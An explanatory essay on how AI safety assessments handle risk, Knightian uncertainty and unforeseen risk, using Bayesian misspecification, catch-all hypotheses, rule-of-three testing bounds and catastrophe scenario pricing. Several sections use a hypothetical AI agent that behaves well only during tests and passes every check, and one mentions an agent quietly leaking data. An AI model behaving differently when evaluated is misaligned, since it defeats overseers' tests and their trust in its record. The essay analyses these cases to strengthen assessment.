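# How theories of AI safety handle uncertainty, and where formal frameworks miss unforeseen risk

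## What is the difference between risk, uncertainty and unforeseen risk?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field write arguments, mathematical models and company policies that have to account for gaps in what anyone knows about the systems and their surroundings. Economists, statisticians and decision scientists named such gaps long before AI safety existed, though they do not all use the names in the same way.

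A *risk* is a possible harm whose outcomes people can list and whose probabilities they know or can estimate. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people can list the outcomes but have no good basis for giving each one a single probability. An *unforeseen risk*, or unknown unknown, is a possible harm that nobody making the assessment has thought of.

### Knight's distinction and what it left out

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His test was whether anyone can form a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but its records of many comparable houses let it predict losses across the group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group, because the decision is nearly unique. The manufacturer will form an opinion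 and probably also judge how reliable it is, but Knight saw no valid way to calculate the chance that it is wrong.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. No two houses are exactly alike, and every business decision has some precedent, so statistics and estimates differ only in degree. Similarly, whether an older AI model's test record counts as evidence about its successor depends on how alike two cases must be to go into one group.

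Knight said little about harms that nobody has imagined. He added, almost in passing, a further factor for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, point out that he never stated whether people know the set of possible events under uncertainty, though he implied that they do. Writing about financial crises, they distinguish three categories: known events whose likelihoods are known or can be estimated, known events whose likelihoods are neither known nor estimable, and events that nobody had conceived to be possible. They apply the term "Knightian" to both of the last two. Reserving it for cases where people can list the outcomes avoids giving two quite different predicaments the same label.

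An unforeseen event is also different from a rare one. A hundred-year storm sits in the tail of a known probability distribution, so insurers can price it, but no market can price an event that nobody knows to consider. Barth and Schreft add that an unforeseen event changes category once it has happened: the first pandemic was outside all experience, but later ones belong to a known class.

Foresight also depends on the observer. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme and unpredictable events, observed that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for many people but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft wanted a less subjective definition, so they count an event as a black swan even if someone had imagined it, provided that people badly misunderstood what it would mean. For a safety assessment, it is usually more useful to ask only which possibilities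 the assessors had listed.

### The three levels in one machine

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use the example of a car's automated emergency brake. The system uses machine learning to help sense its surroundings, assesses the situation and overrides the driver when a crash looks likely. Braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm.

A random hardware fault in a sensor is a risk in the strict sense, because engineers can test many copies of the part, count the failures and trace how a failure spreads through the system.

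Heavy traffic is harder to assess because the car may have to share the road with automated vehicles from other manufacturers, built to different norms, and their joint behaviour is difficult to predict. An engineer can list what might go wrong, such as a collision, a needless stop or a jam, but has no record of such traffic long enough to support a probability, which makes this a case of Knightian uncertainty.

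Examples of unforeseen risks can only come from hindsight, because a risk is no longer unforeseen once someone has named it. Rueß and Burton mention that a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. Before any engineer knew this, a list of braking hazards would have omitted manhole covers, and its readers would not have noticed the omission. Once engineers knew, they could count the false reflections, and the harm became an ordinary risk.

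Decision scientists also use the term *deep uncertainty*, which overlaps with these levels. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it means that experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible results. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds the system's boundaries to this list. If two experts each hold a definite probability that a new AI system will cause a disaster, but their figures differ a hundredfold, a government that consults both faces deep uncertainty even though neither expert faces Knightian uncertainty. RAND recommends planning from the start to adjust policies as information comes in, and choosing policies that hold up across a wide range of plausible futures, though someone still has to think of those futures.

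### Chance and lack of knowledge

A second distinction is between uncertainty that comes from chance, which statisticians call *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, which they call *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds on both, but could look up only the second answer in a dictionary. A single coin can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains that a thousand flips teach a person a great deal about whether a coin is biased but don't make the next flip any less random.

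Whether an outcome is attributed to chance or to ignorance depends on how the problem is modeled. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a tossed coin, whose fall someone could predict better than chance if they knew its full physical state. Knight had already remarked that identical dice thrown in the same way must fall the same way.

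Some people doubt that the distinction matters for decisions. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that uncertainty is personal and that probability can describe it whatever its source. Knight partly agreed, saying that a person who faces a single decision turns an opinion into rough odds and acts on them as on any other odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the argument when someone has to decide immediately. But people can often postpone a decision or try to learn more, and then it matters a lot whether there is anything more to learn.

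More data can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged if they come from the wrong place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the usual definition, which holds that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. In region A, where all the data come from, every observation is a fair coin flip regardless of the switch. In region B, an observation reveals the switch's position. Someone predicting an observation in region B starts with one bit of uncertainty (an even choice between two answers) and still has one bit after a million observations from region A. A single observation from region B would remove it.

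The result weakens only slowly as data from region B are added. Young shows that if these data make up a fraction η of the sample, a sample much smaller than 1/η gives almost no information about that region. For example, a test fleet would need to make roughly a million drives to learn much about a condition that arises on one drive in a million. Engineers often estimate a system's uncertainty by training several neural networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young proves that under one common kind of training, this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. The work is a recent preprint and its main example is deliberately simple, but the proof for that example is only a few lines long and easy to check.

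### Choosing with and without probabilities

A hypothetical company has to decide how much access to give an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The company considers two possibilities. The agent is either reliable, making a harmful error in one task in 1,000, or careless, making one in one task in 20. These two descriptions form the company's *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world that a reasoner considers possible.

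Before any test the company gives the careless hypothesis a probability of 20%. This is the *prior* probability. The agent then completes 60 test tasks without a harmful error. A reliable agent would manage that about 94% of the time and a careless one about 4.6% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

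(0.2 × 0.046) / (0.2 × 0.046 + 0.8 × 0.94) ≈ 0.012

Given the evidence, the careless hypothesis has a probability of about 1.2%, called its *posterior* probability. Suppose the company values the possible results as follows.

| | Agent is reliable | Agent is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | +10 | −100 |
| Restricted access | +4 | +1 |

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Before the tests, full access has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and restricted access has an expected value of 3.4. After the tests, the figures are about 8.7 and 4.0, so the better choice changes from restricted to full access.

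A company that does not trust its prior can use the *worst-case rule*, which is to choose the action whose worst result across all the hypotheses is least bad. The worst result of full access is −100 and that of restricted access is +1, so the company would restrict access. The rule uses no probabilities, which makes it attractive under Knightian uncertainty. The 60 clean tests do not change the choice as long as the careless hypothesis stays in the class. Economists use a version of the rule when they choose a policy by its worst result over a set of models close to the one they believe in. Barth and Schreft object that considering only nearby models limits the method to fine adjustments of existing policy.

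Both rules use the same table, and it has no column for an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Such an agent in effect has a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero because Bayes' rule updates by multiplying the prior. The worst-case rule also leaves the agent out, since it compares only the outcomes in the table. Statisticians use the term *misspecification* for cases where no hypothesis in the class is true.

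### The parts of a formal framework

A *formal framework* is a theory or procedure that draws safety conclusions from explicitly stated outcomes, hypotheses, assumptions or thresholds. Four parts stay fixed while someone uses it:

- the list of outcomes
- the hypothesis class
- the definition of harm
- the assumptions that connect the model with the world

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, has all four in plain view. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a set of possible outcomes, a space of candidate rules for predicting them, and a loss function that states how bad each wrong prediction is. The usual assumption is that all examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The program looks for a rule h with a low expected loss, R(h), over that distribution, but can measure the loss only on the examples it has. (Machine learning researchers call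 R(h) the "risk" of the rule, which is a narrower, technical use of the word.)

Instead of one answer the program can give a set of answers that is likely to contain the true one. A coverage guarantee then states that the true outcome falls inside the set with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small number δ. If a miss counts as the harm, the probability of harm is at most δ. Guarantees of safety have the same form, with d for the bound:

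If the assumptions hold, then P(harm) ≤ d.

This is a *conditional guarantee*, because δ leaves out the chance that an assumption is false. If tomorrow's cases come from a different distribution, the theorem is still true but gives no probability of error for them. δ may also be an average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage over all cases together from coverage for each particular case. With δ = 0.05, a guarantee of the first kind allows a medical test to be wrong every time for one group of patients, provided that the group makes up at most 5% of all patients.

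The emergency brake example follows the same pattern, except that it aims to rule out harm instead of limiting it to a small probability. Rueß and Burton suppose that engineers can identify a set S of "known" safe states, where harm means leaving S, and then prove that braking in any of these states always keeps the car in S. The proof depends on the engineers having identified S correctly, but Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering cannot cope with learning systems in open environments, where nobody can specify every condition in advance.

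### Why future AI systems raise all three levels at once

Some harms from a future AI system will resemble those of present systems closely enough that people can apply the present systems' error rates to them. Other harms have been identified, but nobody has a rate for them, and there may be more that nobody has identified. An assessor has to deal with all three kinds in one document.

The most obvious reason it is hard to put a probability on harm from a new AI system is that the system does not exist yet. Knight's measurable risk requires a group of similar cases, and the assessor has to build that group from earlier systems, which may or may not be similar in the ways that matter.

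A software update can also turn a measured risk back into Knightian uncertainty. An error rate measured before the update describes the earlier version. It may still be a fair guide to the new one, but that is a judgment rather than a measurement. Rueß and Burton list updates after release, along with components of unknown origin, among the things that make a system's behaviour hard to predict.

Finally, using a system changes the conditions it was tested under. Drivers who trust an automatic brake may start to follow the car in front at shorter distances than the engineers tested. Rueß and Burton warn that operating conditions can shift over time and produce combinations that the designers never considered. Knight saw the same difficulty in business, where learning takes time and the situation and the learner both change in the meantime.

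## Why can a framework with fixed boundaries miss a risk?

The hypothetical company's table had no column for an AI agent that behaves well only during tests, so the company could do every calculation correctly and still give such an agent full access. Leaving out a possibility affects what the listed probabilities mean, what the evidence can show and how confident the company becomes. Adding a "something else" column only partly solves the problem.

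### Outcomes that get no probability

Suppose assessors give a new system a 97% chance of causing no harm, a 2% chance of a data leak and a 1% chance of a costly outage. These figures add up to 100% only because the assessors divided all the probability among the outcomes on their list. A reader may conclude from the total that any other harm must be very unlikely, but the assessors never considered other harms.

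Leonard Savage knew about this limit. He helped found Bayesian decision theory, which combines Bayes' rule with expected value. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes him summarizing this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with crossing a bridge when you come to it. In what he called a *small world*, people can always look before they leap, but in a large world they cannot work out some of the consequences until they get there. *Making decisions in large worlds* says Savage firmly held that his theory was valid only in small worlds.

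Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces an example that Savage gave in a debate among statisticians published in 1962. A chemist who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one, but it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' rule will turn thermometer readings into a probability for each possible melting point, but only under the same assumption, so the calculation leaves out the chance that there is none.

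Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses the word "frame" for the variables, categories and models that an analyst chooses before calculating. Anything left out of the frame does not widen the error bars and, in his words, "does not appear at all". He argues that such omissions explain many of the worst failures of quantitative work. His example is the financial risk models used before the 2008 crisis, which did not include the scenario of mortgages failing together across many regions. Similarly, a safety factor that lets a beam carry 1.5 times its expected load gives a margin against overloading, but not necessarily against a kind of failure that nobody listed. Fauriat's paper is a review without new data, and he discloses that a language model wrote its prose, but neither affects the point about error bars, which follows from how people calculate them.

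### Hypotheses with a prior of zero

A framework can list every outcome and still lack the hypothesis that explains them. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, if it is careless. If she started with even odds, she should now put the odds that the kitchen is careless at more than three million to one.

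A real inspector would probably start to suspect her test strips. If the strips were contaminated, every dish would be certain to test positive. If she had given this hypothesis a prior of only 1 in 1,000 and divided the rest equally between the other two, her result would have raised its probability to about 86%. With a prior of zero, its probability would stay at zero however many more dishes tested positive.

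The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed Cromwell's rule as a safeguard. It reserves priors of zero for logical falsehoods and priors of one for logical truths. People can follow this rule only for hypotheses they have thought of. The hypothesis that the strips were contaminated had a prior of zero even though no one had decided to give it one.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a limitation of Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem, which states that Bayesian updating will, under certain conditions, converge on the truth with probability one. The prior supplies that probability, and the theorem requires the truth to be among the hypotheses the prior covers. If the truth is missing, the calculation still assigns probability one to eventually finding it. An analyst who trusted the calculation alone would see no reason to look for a missing hypothesis.

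### Growing confidence in the least wrong hypothesis

Suppose that an event has a true rate of 0.5 and happens in 50 of 100 trials, but the analysts have considered only two possible rates, 0.4 and 0.7. They compare how probable each rate makes the evidence:

(0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰) / (0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) = (0.24 / 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 800

The evidence favours 0.4 by about 800 to 1. Analysts who began with even odds would now be 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. If the event kept happening half the time, the odds for 0.4 would be about 10²⁹ to 1 after 1,000 trials.

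The odds grow so quickly because each trial multiplies them, on average, by the same factor. Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of an observation's true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is about 0.020 per trial for the rate of 0.4 and about 0.087 for the rate of 0.7. The difference of 0.067 adds up to 6.7 over 100 trials, so the odds grow by a factor of e^6.7, or roughly 800. The posterior therefore measures how well a hypothesis fits compared with the others on the list, and 0.4 is favored over 0.7 even though both are wrong.

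Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when a model is wrong, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. Gelman and Shalizi explain that these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much larger hypothesis classes. In a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that more data generally do not help and that the posterior's own margins of error are no longer reliable.

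Berk also showed that the set may contain more than one hypothesis and that the posterior need not converge on any one of them. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only the rates 0.2 and 0.8 for heads, which are equally wrong. If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, the evidence favours 0.8 by about a million to one, and if 45 do, it favours 0.2 by the same margin. Neither result is unusual for a fair coin, so which false hypothesis the person becomes almost certain of depends on chance.

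Sometimes the posterior does not even find the least wrong hypothesis in any reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated artificial data in which the correct prediction was a flat line. About half the points lay exactly on the line and the rest were scattered around it. Every model they considered wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The simplest model contained the flat line, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models that predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that researchers still need to study whether this happens with real data. Overconfidence does occur in practice, and *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents it in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience.

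One remedy is to give the evidence less weight by raising its probabilities to a power below one. In one experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, their method gave a power of about 0.4. That power would reduce the 800-to-1 odds in the example above to about 14 to 1. The analysts would be less overconfident but would still not consider the true rate of 0.5.

How much misspecification matters for safety depends on the purpose. Someone who expects 40 harmful events in 100 trials and gets 50 has made a moderate mistake. But the hypothesis that best fits the bulk of the data may be badly wrong about the rare cases that cause most of the harm. Gelman and Shalizi say that misspecification can affect the quantity of interest profoundly or not at all, or anywhere in between.

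### Adding "something else" to the list

The obvious fix is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that all the listed hypotheses are false. Savage recommended one in the 1962 debate. He admitted that its probability would be vague, but thought it would work well enough as long as people could honestly call it improbable.

The statistician George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given the hypothesis "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" does not describe any particular penny. Bayes' rule requires a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, and we can't assign one under a catch-all like this.

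Suppose the food inspector gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and divides the remaining 99% equally between the careful and the careless kitchen. Her five positive tests are very improbable for both kitchens. The catch-all's posterior would be zero if it made those results impossible and about 98% if it made them certain, and she has no basis for choosing a figure between these extremes. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point in general terms, citing *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008). They say that even if someone could calculate a probability for the evidence under the catch-all, including the catch-all would usually change the results substantially.

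Lindley, defending the Bayesian side, would give other hypotheses a small probability, ε, and treat his results as conditional on the hypotheses that shared the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to one, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that people should include a catch-all hypothesis but not assign it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop his idea by leaving both its prior and the probability of the evidence under it as unknown symbols. The inspector then cannot calculate the probability that the kitchen is careless, but she can still say it is over three million times the probability that the kitchen is careful, because the unknowns cancel out of the ratio. When she thinks that the strips might be contaminated, she takes a prior for this new hypothesis out of the catch-all and leaves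 the ratio between the older hypotheses unchanged. Her five earlier tests can then count in favour of the new hypothesis.

This method solves the problem of the permanent zero, but only after someone has thought of the missing hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn deliberately leave the decision to introduce a new hypothesis outside their model. This gap is serious for a safety argument that rules out every listed way of failing and concludes that the system is safe. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that reasoning by elimination is not justified if we have reason to think that plausible alternatives are missing from the list.

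### Counting the chance that the analysis is wrong

An assessor who cannot describe what is missing can still ask how likely it is that the analysis has a serious flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

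P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a risk of 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for roughly ten of the eleven. If the analysts refined their work until it gave a risk of 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. For very small risks, therefore, it is often more useful to check the argument than to make the estimate inside it more precise.

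A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also describe cases from physics. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, was then unknown, so he could not have put it on any list.

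A flawed analysis can still reach a true conclusion. A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States relied on an estimate that one exotic process had a risk below 2 in a billion per year of destroying the Earth. The argument depended partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected argument lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion per year.

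For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in a report could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. But an estimate of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also argue that their formula wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. With no plausible way for a pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems equally dangerous, and the two risks cancel out.

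A more serious weakness is that nobody knows what value to give P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed. This term is the catch-all again. In the example above, setting it to 1 in 10 would raise the total risk to about 1,000 in a million, while setting it to zero would lower the total to just below 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues thought few people would claim to know this value for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Whether it could be estimated from a record of past surprises is a separate statistical question. The formula is therefore better at showing when a tiny estimate deserves little trust than at producing a replacement.

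It also shows that a second argument would help if its flaws were independent of those in the first. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk would fall from about 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain stars would still rule out a danger to the Earth. However, two arguments are not independent if they leave out the same possibility.

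### The reply that a conditional guarantee is still true

Defenders of formal methods can point out that none of this refutes a conditional guarantee, which remains true even if an assumption is false. In the 1962 debate, Lindley said that all probabilities are conditional, and Barnard agreed.

This is correct, but people who use a guarantee usually need to know how likely harm is, whether or not the assumptions hold. The formula from Ord and colleagues gives a limit:

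P(harm) ≤ d + P(an assumption is false)

If a proof bounds a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false, the total risk could be as high as about 1%. The same calculation applies to a proof about an AI system when the proof depends on a model of the system's surroundings.

Barnard's own objection was that people cannot compare probabilities that rest on different assumptions. Two AI systems might each come with a guarantee of 1 in a million, but if one guarantee rests on assumptions that are almost certainly true and the other on doubtful ones, the systems would not be equally safe. Another participant, the statistician I. J. Good, suggested making a conditional bet, which is void if the condition turns out to be false. A company that releases an AI system cannot void its decision when an assumption fails, because the harm is just as real.

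If Lindley's defence has a weakness, it is that people forget the conditions. Egon Pearson, also a statistician, remarked in the debate that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget this by the time they reach the answer. Fauriat describes how this happens in engineering projects, where a heat specialist predicts a temperature under certain assumptions and a structural specialist then treats it as a fact. After many such steps, the result may have eight significant digits and no record of the assumptions behind it. A conditional guarantee is useful if its conditions are kept with it and someone is responsible for checking them.

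### The reply that informal judgement has boundaries too

People who judge a risk without any formal framework also consider a limited set of possibilities, and they rarely write it down. The question about californium is in plain English, yet it leaves out the same alternatives as the calculation. Fauriat believes that all reasoning, formal or informal, has this limit.

If he is right, giving up formal frameworks would not remove the problem and might make it harder to notice. A colleague can read a written list of hypotheses and ask what is missing. Gelman and Shalizi quote the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that formal methods blind people who follow them blindly but improve the vision of those who use them intelligently.

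Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis, but people who use it can still stop and question their hypotheses, just as the food inspector, using informal judgement, can start to suspect her test strips halfway through a meal. Gelman and Shalizi recommend doing this routinely, by simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. This check does not require a rival hypothesis. If the rate in the earlier example really were 0.4, an event would happen at least 50 times in 100 trials about 2.7% of the time, which is mildly suspicious. It would happen at least 500 times in 1,000 trials only about once in ten billion attempts. As the data come in, the evidence that 0.4 is false grows along with the posterior odds for 0.4.

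Gelman and Shalizi found such a misfit in their own work on American elections. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data showed that it did not, so they had to let the effect vary. They then found that the gap in voting between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

Fauriat objects that any procedure for checking a frame has a frame of its own, since someone has to decide what to check. No check is complete, then, but he does not conclude that checks are useless. The election example shows that they can reveal a mistake nobody was looking for, though only if the omission has already affected the data. An agent that behaves well only during tests would pass all 60 of the company's tests, so its results would perfectly fit the hypothesis that it is reliable.

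In such cases the missing possibility has to come from somewhere else. According to Fauriat, either someone with a different point of view suggests it or people come across it by exploring. He adds that some exploration is unacceptable because the damage would be too great or irreversible.

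## Can the chance of something nobody has thought of be estimated?

Ord and colleagues could not give a value for one term of their formula, the probability of harm if the analysis is flawed. With a long record of similar events, statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Catastrophes have no such record, so insurers and planners have developed other methods, but these still depend on someone thinking of the harm.

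### Estimates from a record of similar cases

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and call this the *rule of three*.

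The hypothetical company's 60 clean tests give a limit of 3/60, or 5%, which is the careless agent's error rate. The company would need 3,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to the reliable agent's rate of one error in 1,000 tasks.

The rule does not require a list of causes. A test fleet that drove over enough manhole covers would have recorded some needless braking before any engineer knew about false radar reflections. But the testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. If an agent quietly leaks data and nobody checks for leaks, the test will record no failure.

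Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a second method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next case will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a register holds 1,000 incidents involving AI systems, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This is because 30 of the 1,000 incidents have no match among the other 999, so each of the 30 would have been new to someone who knew only the others.

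The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If they treat every incident as its own kind, the estimate rises to 100%, and if they use three broad categories, it is probably zero.

Ecologists use a related method to estimate how many species they have missed, and it would also work for lists of hazards. Suppose two teams each list 100 hazards, and only five hazards appear on both lists. Each team has missed at least the 95 hazards that only the other team listed, and the usual estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000. If 99 hazards appear on both lists, the estimate is about 101. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to list the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

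The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. A new model or a new group of users can suddenly make that assumption false. Neither method accounts for severity. The 3% chance of a new kind of incident covers both nuisances and disasters, and a register of small incidents doesn't show how the 3% divides between them.

### How long it takes to test for very rare failures

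For severe harms, the acceptable failure rate may be too low for anyone to verify by testing. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

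They calculate what a period of perfect operation can show about software. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer has no prior opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three would require three times as long to set a 95% upper limit of one failure per billion hours.

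Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running ten copies at once could expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could expect to wait about 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

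Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair brings a smaller improvement. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure rates of one experimental program after each of its first six repairs. By their estimate, the program would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

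A good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software.

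An observer who starts with strong and well-founded beliefs needs less testing. But in one example, a tester can run the software for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The tester essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini still held to their basic message in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. They argued that with so many test hours available, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including whatever decides if an answer is right. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

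Widely used products can accumulate a billion hours quickly because the hours from all copies are added together. An AI service that carries out a billion tasks a day could confirm a failure rate below one in a billion tasks after three days without a failure. However, the operator would learn this only after release, and any failures would have harmed real users.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

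Insurers in the United States already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, they had to estimate how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The official scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for advanced AI. It divides catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An agency would write a detailed account of a new catastrophe, which moves it from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate community of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to its overall estimate, publish it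 and start again.

For each type of risk, the model describes the cumulative result up to time t as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second a random fluctuation around it. N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, which arrive at an average rate λ, and each Z is the loss from one of them, with an average of ξ. The exercise deals only with the catastrophes, whose expected cost per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues add up this product for the observed and the imagined catastrophes to get what they call the process-knowable risk estimate:

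estimated yearly loss = sum of λξ (observed) + sum of λξ (imagined)

Suppose outages of an AI service happen once every two years and cost $10 million each, which gives an expected loss of $5 million a year. Scenario writers then imagine an attack on a power grid, which underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $4 billion. That adds $20 million a year, so the total is $25 million, whereas an analyst who relied only on the record would estimate $5 million.

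In the model, an analyst who does no organised speculation might still think of the attack, with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate differs from the full one by (π − 1)λξ, which makes it $15 million too low when π = 0.25. The analyst also underestimates how widely the losses could vary, which matters to anyone who has to hold money in reserve. Carpenter and colleagues find that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and that its advantage shrinks if other analysts get better at imagining catastrophes on their own. An agency should continue speculating as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost.

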